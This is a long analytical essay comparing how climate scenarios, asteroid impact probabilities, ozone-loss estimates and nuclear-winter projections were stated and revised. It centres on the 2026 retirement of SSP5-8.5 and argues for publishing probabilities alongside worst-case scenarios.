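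The replacement was published on 7 April 2026. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill et al., 2026) sets out the design of seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. It says that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the outcome was not settled in advance, and that some of the scientists involved had expected a more extreme top scenario than the one the committee chose.

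Van Vuuren and colleagues also dropped pathways at the low end of the emissions range. In the lowest of the old scenarios, global emissions fell fast from 2020, which did not happen. Every new scenario exceeds 1.5°C of warming, at least for a time.

The committee also declined to give probabilities. It required each scenario to be plausible, which it defined as having a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring" and acknowledged is a subjective judgement. Other researchers have published probabilistic projections of emissions, but in the committee's view these rest on choices that are not widely shared in the field. The committee asked for a High scenario "as high as plausible" and a Very Low one "as low as plausible", and expected people to consider both less likely than those in between. It warned that the Medium scenario, which continues the policies of 2025, is not the "most likely" one,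 and that the High scenario, in which governments abandon climate policies, is not business as usual. Readers can therefore tell roughly how the committee would rank the scenarios, but not whether it would give the High one a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance.

The final scenarios appeared on 1 September 2026. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

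| Scenario | Net CO₂ emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Central estimate of warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old highest) | about 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High (new highest) | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium (policies of 2025) | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| Very Low (new lowest) | 310 | 1.6°C |
| SSP1-1.9 (old lowest) | about 110 | 1.5°C |

The highest scenarios of the three previous generations had all led to between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming, so this was the first time the top of the range had fallen. According to *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026), the final version of the High scenario cut total CO₂ from fossil fuels up to 2100 by another fifth, from 4,349 billion tonnes in April's provisional version to 3,438 billion. The central estimate of warming stayed at about 3.3°C, so changes in other gases, air pollution or the calculation itself must have offset this cut.

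In the new High scenario, coal use in 2100 is only 1.5 times its 2025 level. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026), Pielke accepts that level as extreme but plausible. He objects that the committee released no formal analysis to support its judgement. He also finds it odd that carbon per unit of energy, which has fallen by about 0.4% a year since 1900, continues to fall at that rate only until 2050 in the scenario.

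### Did policy make it implausible?

Hausfather and colleagues think that climate policy accounts for less than half of the fall from 4.7°C to 2.9°C. To estimate where the world seemed to be heading before the policies, they averaged the no-policy scenarios in an IPCC database, which gave about 3.5°C. The provisional Medium scenario led to 2.8°C, so they credit policy and technology with about 0.7°C, rather than the full 1.7°C between RCP8.5 and the Medium scenario. They say the true counterfactual is unknowable, but two outside estimates from before the 2015 Paris Agreement are close to their average: 3.5°C from the International Energy Agency and 3.6°C from Climate Action Tracker, a group that follows national policies.

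In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke argues that the scenario was already implausible when it was written. He compares it to a forecast of his son's height. His son grew from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16, and at that rate would have been nine feet tall at 28. He stopped growing at six feet two, but not because his parents took good care of him. Pielke says the modellers similarly extended China's coal boom of the 2000s for a century. They also set no geological limit on the coal supply and assumed that solar power would no longer get cheaper at its usual pace, although its cost had been falling for fifty years.

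The analogy is a little too convenient, since the range of human heights is well known and in 2011 nobody knew when coal use would level off. But the specific objections did not need hindsight. Coal reserves and solar prices were public, and Pielke reports that in 1990 the researcher Jesse Ausubel, reviewing the first IPCC report, complained that its "business as usual" scenario reversed a long decline in the carbon content of energy.

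The two sides disagree less about RCP8.5 than their tone suggests. Hausfather and colleagues concede that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, and maintain only that a doubling was plausible. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new scenarios, defended RCP8.5 more strongly, telling McSweeney and colleagues that it "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010.

It is harder to say how much of the 0.7°C is due to policy. Pielke says that every scenario in the RCP and SSP families assumed some return to coal. If so, an average over similar scenarios starts too high, and the effect of policy is smaller. Hausfather and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. Their 2022 database already includes some of the fall in clean energy prices, so it probably understates the emissions that modellers expected in 2011. The 0.7°C also includes the effect of technology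 that might have improved without policy. Hausfather and colleagues reply that governments paid for much of that improvement, through American research in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and later Chinese investment. The 0.7°C is a fair estimate of how far modellers' expectations have fallen, but it is much weaker evidence of how much warming policy has prevented, because an average of published scenarios was not a forecast of what would happen without policy.

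### A revision read as a confession

On 16 May 2026, President Trump wrote on his social media site that the "United Nations TOP Climate Committee" had "just admitted" that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He added "GOOD RIDDANCE!" The New York Post reported that the IPCC had "quietly adjusted" its scenarios, and The Australian wrote that scientists had "quietly scrapped" apocalyptic forecasts.

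McSweeney and colleagues list what was false in this. The IPCC reviews research and does not write or own the scenarios, which come from a group of scientists under another UN body, the World Climate Research Programme. Nobody had admitted an error, since the paper stated only that the emission levels had become implausible. Nor was the change made "quietly", since Van Vuuren and colleagues had started work at a meeting in June 2023 and invited comments on a draft in an open review in May 2024. Gavin Schmidt calls the excitement a "fantasy version" of a normal update, because new scenarios arrive with every round of CMIP.

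The president also left out that the revision dropped the lowest pathways. Van Vuuren told Harvey that their loss leaves the world in "a much worse situation than we were in 15 years ago". Eos, a magazine about Earth science, stressed that emissions are still rising and that the new scenarios only reduce the projected rise.

A scenario can still be wrong even if it isn't a prediction, because calling it plausible is a claim. Pielke argues that RCP8.5 was never plausible. Many scientists also used it as a prediction. A White House order of May 2025 described that problem more accurately than the president's post did, saying scientists had warned that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading".

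The decision not to publish probabilities probably made it easier to present the 2026 announcement as a confession. Suppose the modellers had put the chance of emissions this high at 5% in 2011, 2% in 2017 and under 1% in 2022 (these figures are invented). People could have seen that the modellers never expected such emissions, and that the announcement was the last in a series of downward revisions. Instead, the first official statement most people heard about the scenario's likelihood was that it was no longer plausible. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Harvey that the reluctance to assign likelihoods had left RCP8.5 "really easily misunderstood", and that she would like to see more of them, especially for the extremes.

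The same problem has already returned with the new scenarios' extensions beyond 2100. If emissions follow the High scenario, warming by about 2150 roughly matches that of RCP8.5 in 2100. Hausfather calculates that the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 is about 25% in the Medium scenario and 60% in the High one. In *Fool Us Once* (2026), Pielke objects that a newspaper article Hausfather co-wrote called such results "forecasts". Van Vuuren and colleagues made the extensions with simple rules, without modelling economies or policies after 2100, so the extensions are not evidence that such emissions are likely.

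Pielke is right about the word, because each percentage covers uncertainty about how the climate responds to a given path of emissions but leaves out the much larger uncertainty about which path people will follow. To get an overall probability, someone has to weight the scenarios. With a 10% weight on High, 40% on Medium and the rest on paths that stay well below 4°C, the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 is 0.1 × 60% + 0.4 × 25% = 16%. If the weight on High rises to 30% and Medium stays at 40%, the chance is 28%. The committee supplied no weights, so a reader who sees "25%" in a newspaper can't tell that it assumes current policies for 125 years.

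### Why an impact probability rises before it falls

Astronomers usually first estimate a new asteroid's orbit after watching it for only a few days or weeks, though the full orbit takes years. A tiny error in its measured speed grows into a large error in its predicted position. So they can only say that the asteroid will be somewhere in a long, thin zone on the date of a close approach. If Earth lies in that zone, the probability of an impact is roughly the share of the zone that Earth covers.

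If the zone is 33 Earths wide, the probability is 1/33, or about 3%. If more observations shrink the zone to half that width and Earth is still inside, the probability rises to 1/16.5, or about 6%. It rises because astronomers have ruled out half of the places where the asteroid could have been, all of them misses, not because the asteroid changed course or anyone made a mistake. Another halving would give 12%. For nearly every asteroid, the edge of the zone eventually moves past Earth, and the probability drops to zero.

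The rise so far is no reason to expect a further rise. If the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in the first zone, there is about a 50% chance that the smaller zone will still contain Earth. The next figure is therefore equally likely to be 6% or zero, so the average is still 3%.

With smaller steps the pattern is stranger. Say that each week's observations trim a tenth of the zone, starting from a probability of 1%. Nine times out of ten the probability rises by a ninth, to 1.11% in the first week, and one time in ten it falls to zero. A graph of it may climb every week for two months, and anyone who extended the line would conclude that an impact was coming. Yet the chance that the figure will ever triple to 3% is only about one in three, and the chance of an impact is still one in a hundred. (In real zones the asteroid is likelier to be near the middle than at the edges, so the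 final drop usually takes several updates.)

This is because any honest probability, about asteroids or anything else, must equal the average of the values it might take tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. A forecaster who expects to say 6% next week already has a reason to say 6% now. A probability p therefore has at most a p/x chance of ever reaching a higher value x, so a 3% forecast should rise to 30% no more than one time in ten.

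The rule also implies how much a forecast should move. If the first figure is p, the squared changes from then until the final 0 or 1 should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a forecast of 10%. For example, if the answer arrives all at once, nine such forecasts in ten drop by 0.1 and one rises by 0.9, so the average squared change is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. A forecaster whose numbers regularly move more than this is overreacting to news, and one whose numbers regularly move less is probably ignoring some. A single forecast shows very little, because most of the average comes from the rare cases in which the event happens.

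### 2024 YR4

A probability doesn't measure the damage an impact would do, so astronomers publish a second number with it. The Torino scale, which they adopted in 1999 at a meeting in Turin, runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with its energy. Level 0 means that the chance is effectively zero or that the object is too small to matter, and level 1 covers routine discoveries. An object with at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth is at level 3 if it could destroy a local area and level 4 if it could devastate a region. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen. According to the official descriptions of the lower levels, new observations will most likely move the object back to 0.

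In late December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to destroy a city. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4, and a month later it reached level 3 for a possible impact on 22 December 2032. Only one asteroid has ever been rated higher. Apophis reached level 4 in December 2004, with a 2.7% chance of an impact in 2029, until older images ruled that impact out within days. These are NASA's figures for 2024 YR4:

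| Date | Chance of hitting Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | just over 1% | |
| 7 February 2025 | 2.3% | |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| April 2025 | | 3.8% |
| June 2025 | | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | | ruled out |

The 3.1% probability was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Six days later it had fallen almost to zero. The European Space Agency had told the public in January that this would probably happen, because such figures often rise at first and then fall quickly to zero.

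The Moon's chance of being hit then rose and fell in the same way. It rose for months because the Moon was still inside the shrinking zone after Earth had left it. In February 2026, when the asteroid was far too faint for other telescopes, the James Webb Space Telescope found it again. The asteroid is now expected to pass about 21,000 km from the Moon's surface.

The 3.1% figure is supported by the well-tested physics behind the calculation and by the similar figures that separate teams in the United States and Europe reached from the same observations. A single miss doesn't prove the figure was right, because it barely tests a probability that low.

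Astronomers had learned to work this way after a false alarm in 1998. On 11 March, Brian Marsden, who directed the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to Earth in October 2028. He wrote that a collision was unlikely but not entirely out of the question. Newspapers put the story on their front pages. By the next day, researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had calculated from the existing observations that the probability of a collision was effectively zero. The asteroid's possible positions formed a very long, thin zone that did not touch Earth. Astronomers then used photographs from 1990 to revise the expected miss distance to nearly a million kilometres.

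Marsden's sentence had the same weakness as the unquantified worst cases in climate science. Readers couldn't tell whether "small" meant one in a hundred or one in a trillion, and other astronomers had no number to check before publication. Afterwards, astronomers agreed to verify one another's calculations before announcing a possible impact, and the Torino scale followed a year later. The 1998 announcement was also a mistake that a calculation could have caught that afternoon, whereas the 3.1% estimate for 2024 YR4 accurately summarized what anyone could know on 18 February 2025.

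### What each form does well

A worst-case scenario is useful to someone who has to prepare for it. Morris compares it to insurance, which people buy against bad outcomes they do not expect. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know how high the water could get, and a scientist studying when an ice sheet becomes unstable has to heat it a lot in the model. Gavin Schmidt gives an example in which an unlikely scenario may even have led to a more realistic answer. Some models of the Greenland ice sheet melted more slowly than the real one even under RCP8.5, so the exaggerated heat may partly make up for modelled ice that responds too little to warming. The IPCC could also describe a world with 4°C of warming only because some of its models reached that temperature, which in practice required SSP5-8.5.

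None of these uses requires a probability, but most decisions that follow from them do. A city deciding whether to spend money on a higher sea wall or on hospitals needs to know whether the extreme flood is a one-in-twenty or a one-in-a-million event. If scientists don't give a probability, the city has to guess, and the history of RCP8.5 suggests that it may treat the most prominent scenario as the expected one. In *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (2026), Pielke compares this to planning a picnic with an excellent weather forecast for Mars.

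Scenarios are also slow to change. Each set involves many research groups, and Gavin Schmidt says updates seem to take a decade but should be possible every year with enough money. As a scenario stays in use, more studies come to rely on it, and retiring it looks more like a reversal.

Forecasters can revise a probability as soon as the evidence changes, and they can score their probabilities over many cases. But large swings can look like confusion to people who haven't been told to expect them, and a rising probability attracts attention just when it is most likely to collapse. A figure of 3% also leaves out what would be destroyed, which is why astronomers add the Torino level.

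The greater difficulty is that emissions are harder to predict than the paths of asteroids. An asteroid's path follows from known forces, astronomers can calculate its uncertainty from the errors of their telescopes, and news coverage of a forecast does not change the orbit. Emissions in 2080 depend on elections, inventions and wars, and partly on how people respond to the projections. Any probability for them would rest on judgement, and two competent teams might differ by a factor of ten. Van Vuuren and colleagues are right that a single precise figure would imply more agreement than exists.

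That is a good reason to publish a wide range, or several teams' figures side by side, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. The committee has already judged that the High scenario has a non-negligible likelihood and that SSP5-8.5 does not, so it must have some rough threshold in mind. If it said, for example, that it would drop a scenario once most members put the chance of such emissions below 1%, readers could see how close the High scenario was to being dropped and would not be surprised if that happened. Modellers could still use the scenario to study ice sheets and plan sea walls, with its low probability printed next to it.

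## Revising an estimate as the science changes: ozone loss and nuclear winter

The argument over RCP8.5 was about how much carbon dioxide people would emit. Scientists who estimated damage to the ozone layer usually assumed constant emissions, but their understanding of the chemistry kept changing. Between 1976 and 1984 the official American estimate of ozone loss more than doubled and then fell by about four-fifths. In 1985 measurements from Antarctica showed that every estimate had left out the worst of the damage. Estimates of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, have changed about as much, and no measurement has shown which is right.

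### Four official estimates in eight years

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 km up, where it absorbs nearly all of the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators because these gases react with almost nothing. That stability also lets them last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule, repeating the cycle many thousands of times.

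Accounts differ on how much ozone loss Rowland and Molina first predicted, even within a single article. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone*, from 1986, first gives their prediction as 20% to 30%, but later describes a newer estimate of about 5% to 9% as only slightly lower than theirs. Both can be right, because the predicted loss depends on emissions. Rowland and Molina expected a loss of roughly 7% to 13% if CFC production stayed at its early-1970s level, and far more if it kept growing.

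The US National Academy of Sciences then took up the question and published four estimates of the eventual loss.

| Report | Eventual global loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7.5% | Chemists realised that chlorine nitrate, a harmless compound, holds some of the chlorine |
| 1979 | 16.5% | A reaction that helps to free chlorine proved much faster than they had thought |
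| 1982 | 5–9% | New measurements implied that less chlorine is free in the lower stratosphere |
| 1984 | 2–4% | More new reaction rates, and allowance for other gases that add ozone |

Most of these changes involved hydroxyl, a fragment of a water molecule. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is held in two "reservoir" compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which don't destroy ozone. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so more hydroxyl means less ozone. In 1977 Carleton Howard and Kenneth Evenson measured a reaction that produces hydroxyl and found it much faster than the accepted value, which is largely why the estimate doubled. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the Academy's panel expected half of the 16.5% loss within 30 years. Later measurements showed that reactions that remove hydroxyl were also faster than previously thought,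 and the estimate came back down.

The Los Angeles Times counted at least 192 chemical reactions in the ozone system, plus 48 that light sets off, and called it a coincidence that most of the better measurements in the early 1980s lowered the estimate of ozone loss. Many people nevertheless took the falling estimates for a trend, which is the same mistake as extending the line on a graph of an asteroid's impact probability.

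The 1984 range was also suspiciously narrow. Each new report had changed the midpoint of the previous range by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4. If the next revision was likely to be about as large, the range around a central estimate of 3% should have been about 1.3% to 7%. The next official estimate, in a draft NASA report of January 1986, was 4.9% to 9.4%.

Donald Wuebbles, who ran one of the main computer models, told the Los Angeles Times at the time that it was "silly" to assume constant emissions, since production had grown by about 10% in each of the previous three years. A 1985 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed for growth. It projected an ozone loss of 26% by 2075 if production grew by 2.5% a year, and up to 60% by the middle of the 21st century if it grew by 4.5%. Many scientists thought those figures were too high.

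The small total was also the result of two large changes that nearly cancelled out. In one of Wuebbles's calculations, ozone fell by 30% in the upper stratosphere and rose by 10% lower down, where there is more of it, for a net loss of 2%. A modest error in either figure would have changed the total a lot.

### What governments and industry did with the numbers

In the mid-1970s DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if credible evidence showed a danger to health. After the 1976 report, American regulators targeted spray cans, where cheap substitutes for CFCs existed, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

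The doubled estimate of 1979 had less effect. According to Jacobs, a British government report said ozone loss was too poorly understood for such figures to mean much. In 1980 the European Community froze its capacity to produce the two main CFCs and required a 30% cut in their use in sprays. The EPA proposed a cap on all American CFC production the same year but dropped the idea after the Reagan administration took office.

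Once the estimates fell, the pressure on industry nearly disappeared. DuPont shut down its search for substitutes in the early 1980s. Rowland told the Los Angeles Times that the industry "jumped all over those low numbers". In March 1985, 43 countries met in Vienna, where the United States hoped for an immediate ban on CFCs in sprays. The countries agreed only to study the problem, disclose their production and meet again in 1987.

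The Academy had estimated in 1982 that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Even the lowest official estimate of ozone loss, 2% to 4%, therefore implied 24,000 to 120,000 extra cases a year. That estimate looked like good news because people compared it with the 16.5% they had heard before.

### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay was falling by about 40% every spring, compared with the 1960s. They had used a ground instrument of a type designed in the 1920s. A NASA satellite had recorded the same thing, but Donald Heath, who was responsible for its instrument, said his team had suspected a fault because the values were so low. (On another point the suspicion would have been justified.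 The satellite also showed ozone over the United States falling by 1.5% a year, which was far too much, because the instrument was deteriorating in orbit.)

According to nearly all the models, the world should have lost about half a percent of its ozone by then. "The chemistry's not there," Rowland said of the models.

The missing chemistry happens on ice particles in thin stratospheric clouds. These clouds form over Antarctica in winter, when a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air and it gets cold enough. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Wuebbles proposed that the two reservoir compounds, which barely react with each other as gases, react quickly on the surface of the particles. This releases chlorine gas and leaves the nitrogen in the particles as nitric acid, so little reactive nitrogen remains in the air to bind the chlorine again. When the sun returns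 in spring, sunlight splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which destroy most of the ozone at cloud level within weeks.

Other scientists blamed solar activity, or winds that lifted ozone-poor air from below. In August and September 1987 NASA flew a research aircraft from southern Chile into the hole and found that ozone fell steeply just where chlorine monoxide rose. Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine attacks ozone, so the finding ruled out solar activity and winds as the main cause.

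The Academy's ranges missed the hole for two reasons. The first is that the method behind them covered only reactions already in the model. Researchers took the measurement error in each reaction rate and calculated how far those errors could move the answer. The 1976 report used this method to give a range of 2% to 20%. Nobody had included a reaction that occurs on ice, so its effect in the calculation was exactly zero.

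The other reason is that a global average was the wrong quantity to look at. If ozone fell by 40% for two months a year over an area of 10 million square kilometres, about 2% of the Earth's surface, the global annual average would fall by only about 0.13% (0.02 × 0.4 × 2/12), so the hole could have existed without contradicting the 1984 estimate.

The 1984 estimate did not hold for the rest of the world either. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by 1.7% to 3% between 1969 and 1986, so the losses that the Academy expected some time in the next century had largely occurred there already.

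Although the 1984 panel could not have estimated the effect of chemistry it did not know about, it could have said that the loss would be 2% to 4% if the models were complete, with perhaps a one-in-ten chance that they lacked something important (the one in ten is invented here). That would have been a modest allowance, given how often the estimate had doubled or halved. There was even a specific warning in November 1984, when Michael Prather, Michael McElroy and Steven Wofsy calculated that the loss could exceed 15% if chlorine rose high enough to overwhelm the nitrogen compounds that hold it in check.

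### A treaty with revision built in

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont and other American producers had accepted the idea of an international limit a year earlier. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recounts in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately set the ozone hole aside because nobody had yet established its cause. They relied on the global models, which now assumed growing emissions. The treaty was thus partly a response to the right danger for incomplete reasons, though the hole must have made the delegates more anxious.

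A 50% cut would not have been enough to close the hole. But the treaty required its members to reassess their controls at least every four years from 1990, using current science. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for richer countries. DuPont had already announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, days after the panel reported losses outside Antarctica.

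The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) is the tenth in the series. About 230 scientists from 30 countries wrote and reviewed it. More than 100 reviewers sent over 3,500 comments on the first drafts, and 74 people met in Geneva to approve the executive summary line by line. The panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Simulations of a world without the treaty show ozone collapsing instead. The next panel finished its executive summary in 2026 and will release the full report at the end of the year, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

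Each panel answers nearly the same questions, so readers can compare the forecasts over time, and the expected recovery date has moved later. The assessments track the combined chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, weighted by how much ozone they destroy. University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes a study of why the date when this measure is expected to return to its 1980 level moved from 2049 in the 2006 report to 2066 in the 2022 report. Part of the 17-year change came from better estimates of how long the gases last in the air, and the rest came from unexpected emissions, including leaks from old equipment and undeclared production.

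The ozone layer's recovery may be delayed further. The treaty does not restrict CFCs and related gases that factories use up in making other chemicals, because experts in the 1990s expected only about 0.5% to leak and this use to decline. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical leakage at 3.6% and reports that the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. The paper calculates that, if leakage continues at that rate, chlorine over the middle latitudes will return to its 1980 level in 2073 (range 2072 to 2077) instead of 2066. The 2066 date for Antarctic ozone is a separate estimate that happens to fall in the same year. These assumptions about factories went largely uncorrected for decades even though the field reviewed itself every four years, which shows that regular reviews do not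 guarantee that anyone checks the inputs.

The ozone holes of 2025 and 2026 show the risk of reading too much into one year. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reported the fifth-smallest hole since 1992. A year later, NOAA (2026) reported the seventh-largest in 48 years of records, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres, up from 18.7 million in 2025. NOAA and NASA scientists attribute the growth to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expect recovery later this century. They are probably right, because levels of ozone-destroying gases change far too slowly to explain an increase of a third in one year. For the same reason, the small hole in 2025 did little to confirm the recovery trend.

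### Nuclear winter, 1983 to 1990

Research on nuclear winter grew out of research on ozone. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks set out to describe what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere, starting with ozone loss. They realised that smoke from the fires might matter more, because soot high in the air absorbs sunlight and keeps it from warming the ground.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known as TTAPS after their initials, estimated the cooling in *Nuclear Winter*, published in *Science* in December 1983. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war put about 225 million tonnes of smoke into the air, and the average land temperature fell from 13°C to about −23°C within weeks. In another case, just 100 megatons aimed at city centres kept land below freezing for months.

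The TTAPS model was a single column of air above dry land, with no oceans, winds or seasons. TTAPS acknowledged this and estimated that heat from the oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30% in continental interiors and 70% near coasts. With those corrections, the 36°C drop becomes about 25°C inland and 11°C on the coast, but most people heard the uncorrected figure.

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model that included winds, seasons and the warmth of the oceans. In the model, smoke was patchy and rain washed much of it out. They found that a war in July would cool northern land by roughly 10°C to 15°C on average, and a war in winter would cool it much less. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), they gave the original apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low level of probability". They also argued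 that climatic catastrophe did not begin at a sharp threshold of megatons.

Journalists called this "nuclear autumn", but Thompson and Schneider did not think it would be mild. They warned that people who survived a war might face famine even in countries that no bomb had hit, because a drop of a few degrees in the growing season can ruin a rice or wheat harvest.

By 1990 TTAPS had largely accepted the smaller number. Their review *Climate and Smoke* estimated that a full-scale war would cool northern mid-latitude land by an average of 10°C to 20°C in summer, and by up to 35°C in places. They presented this as support for their theory. It did support the basic physics, but the average cooling was about half what they had announced in 1983.

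### The charge of campaigning

Sagan described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a magazine with millions of readers, on 30 October 1983, and a public conference in Washington followed the next day. The scientific paper appeared almost eight weeks later. Around the same time, Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger the effect, which he put at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads.

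In 1986, the physicist Russell Seitz accused the group of using a publicity campaign to sell a string of guesses. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist who accepted the basic idea that smoke would cool the ground, wrote in *Nature* the same year that the research had become notorious for "its lack of scientific integrity". Critics complained that the group had promoted its most dramatic results and drawn policy conclusions from a model that left out the oceans.

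Sagan replied that about a hundred scientists had examined the work at a closed meeting in April 1983, months before the public heard of it. He accepted that apocalyptic predictions need stronger evidence than ordinary ones. But only a nuclear war could provide a full test, so he thought scientists who waited for certainty would fail the people at risk.

The reply defends the timing better than the threshold. TTAPS had sought criticism, and the paper stated the model's main limits. But whether to set the threshold at 500 or 2,000 warheads depended on the least certain part of the calculation, and better models soon removed the basis for the threshold. Sagan could have argued for smaller arsenals by pointing out that the risk rises with the number of burning cities, which nobody disputed.

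### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, when Iraqi forces in Kuwait were threatening to set fire to its oil wells, Sagan and Turco warned that the smoke could rise high enough to disrupt the Asian monsoon and damage harvests across South Asia. Sagan compared the possible effect to that of Tambora's eruption in 1815, which made the following summer unusually cold in Europe and North America. The Iraqis set more than 600 wells alight, and some burned until November.

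Under the plume it was dark at noon and temperatures fell by several degrees. But most of the smoke stayed within the lowest 5 or 6 km of the atmosphere, and much of it took up water and washed out within days. The smoke did no measurable harm to the monsoon. A team at the British Met Office had correctly predicted strong cooling nearby and little effect elsewhere in a forecast published that spring, while the wells were burning. Sagan later listed his own Kuwait forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

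Defenders of nuclear winter correctly point out that scattered oil wells do not behave like a burning city, where thousands of fires can merge into a single column of hot air. But two of the scientists who proposed the theory had thought the wells similar enough to make a public forecast about their smoke. Suppose they would have given the smoke an 80% chance of rising high if their understanding of smoke was right, and a 20% chance if it was wrong. When the smoke stayed low, they should have cut their odds of being right by a factor of four. Someone who had always considered the wells a poor model for cities would have had less reason to change their mind.

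### Smaller wars and the dispute over soot

Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War, then revived in 2007 when Alan Robock, Toon and colleagues used modern climate models to study a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed 100 bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima and 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere. In their simulations, the world cooled by an average of 1.25°C for several years and was still 0.5°C cooler after a decade. For a war between the United States and Russia with 150 million tonnes of soot, the world cooled by 7°C to 8°C and was still about 4°C cooler after ten years.

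The long duration was new, because most models of the 1980s simulated only weeks or months and did not extend far into the stratosphere. In the newer models, sunlight heats the soot, the warm air carries it above the rain, and it stays there for years. Estimates of cooling in the first summer had therefore fallen since 1983, while estimates for the following decade rose, and the rise may matter more for harvests. Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) calculated that more than 2 billion people could starve after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Each projection assumes a given amount of soot and that countries stop trading food.

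All this depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which is the product of at least four quantities: the area that burns, the fuel on each square metre, the share of the fuel that becomes soot, and the share of the soot that rises above the rain. If each is uncertain by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about four. An estimate of 5 million tonnes would then have a range of about 1.25 to 20 million.

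In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, published a figure well below that range. They simulated a bomb and the resulting fire in detail, using a suburb of Atlanta as the target, and scaled the result up to 100 bombs. They estimated that only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere. If cooling is proportional to soot, the earlier estimate of 1.25°C of cooling falls to 0.05°C, which is too little to notice. They judged it highly unlikely that such a war would cause significant global cooling.

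Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that an American suburb has much less to burn than the centre of Karachi or Mumbai, and that the simulation covered less than an hour of burning. The Los Alamos team ran more simulations and stood by its conclusion. Two later studies help explain the disagreement. In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, found that the effect on climate depended heavily on how much there was to burn. With little fuel, the smoke stayed low and rain removed it in weeks, but with dense fuel it rose high enough to cool the world for years. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps showed that smoke from a burning city needs heat from condensing water vapour if it is to reach the stratosphere, so a simulation in dry air will keep the smoke too low.

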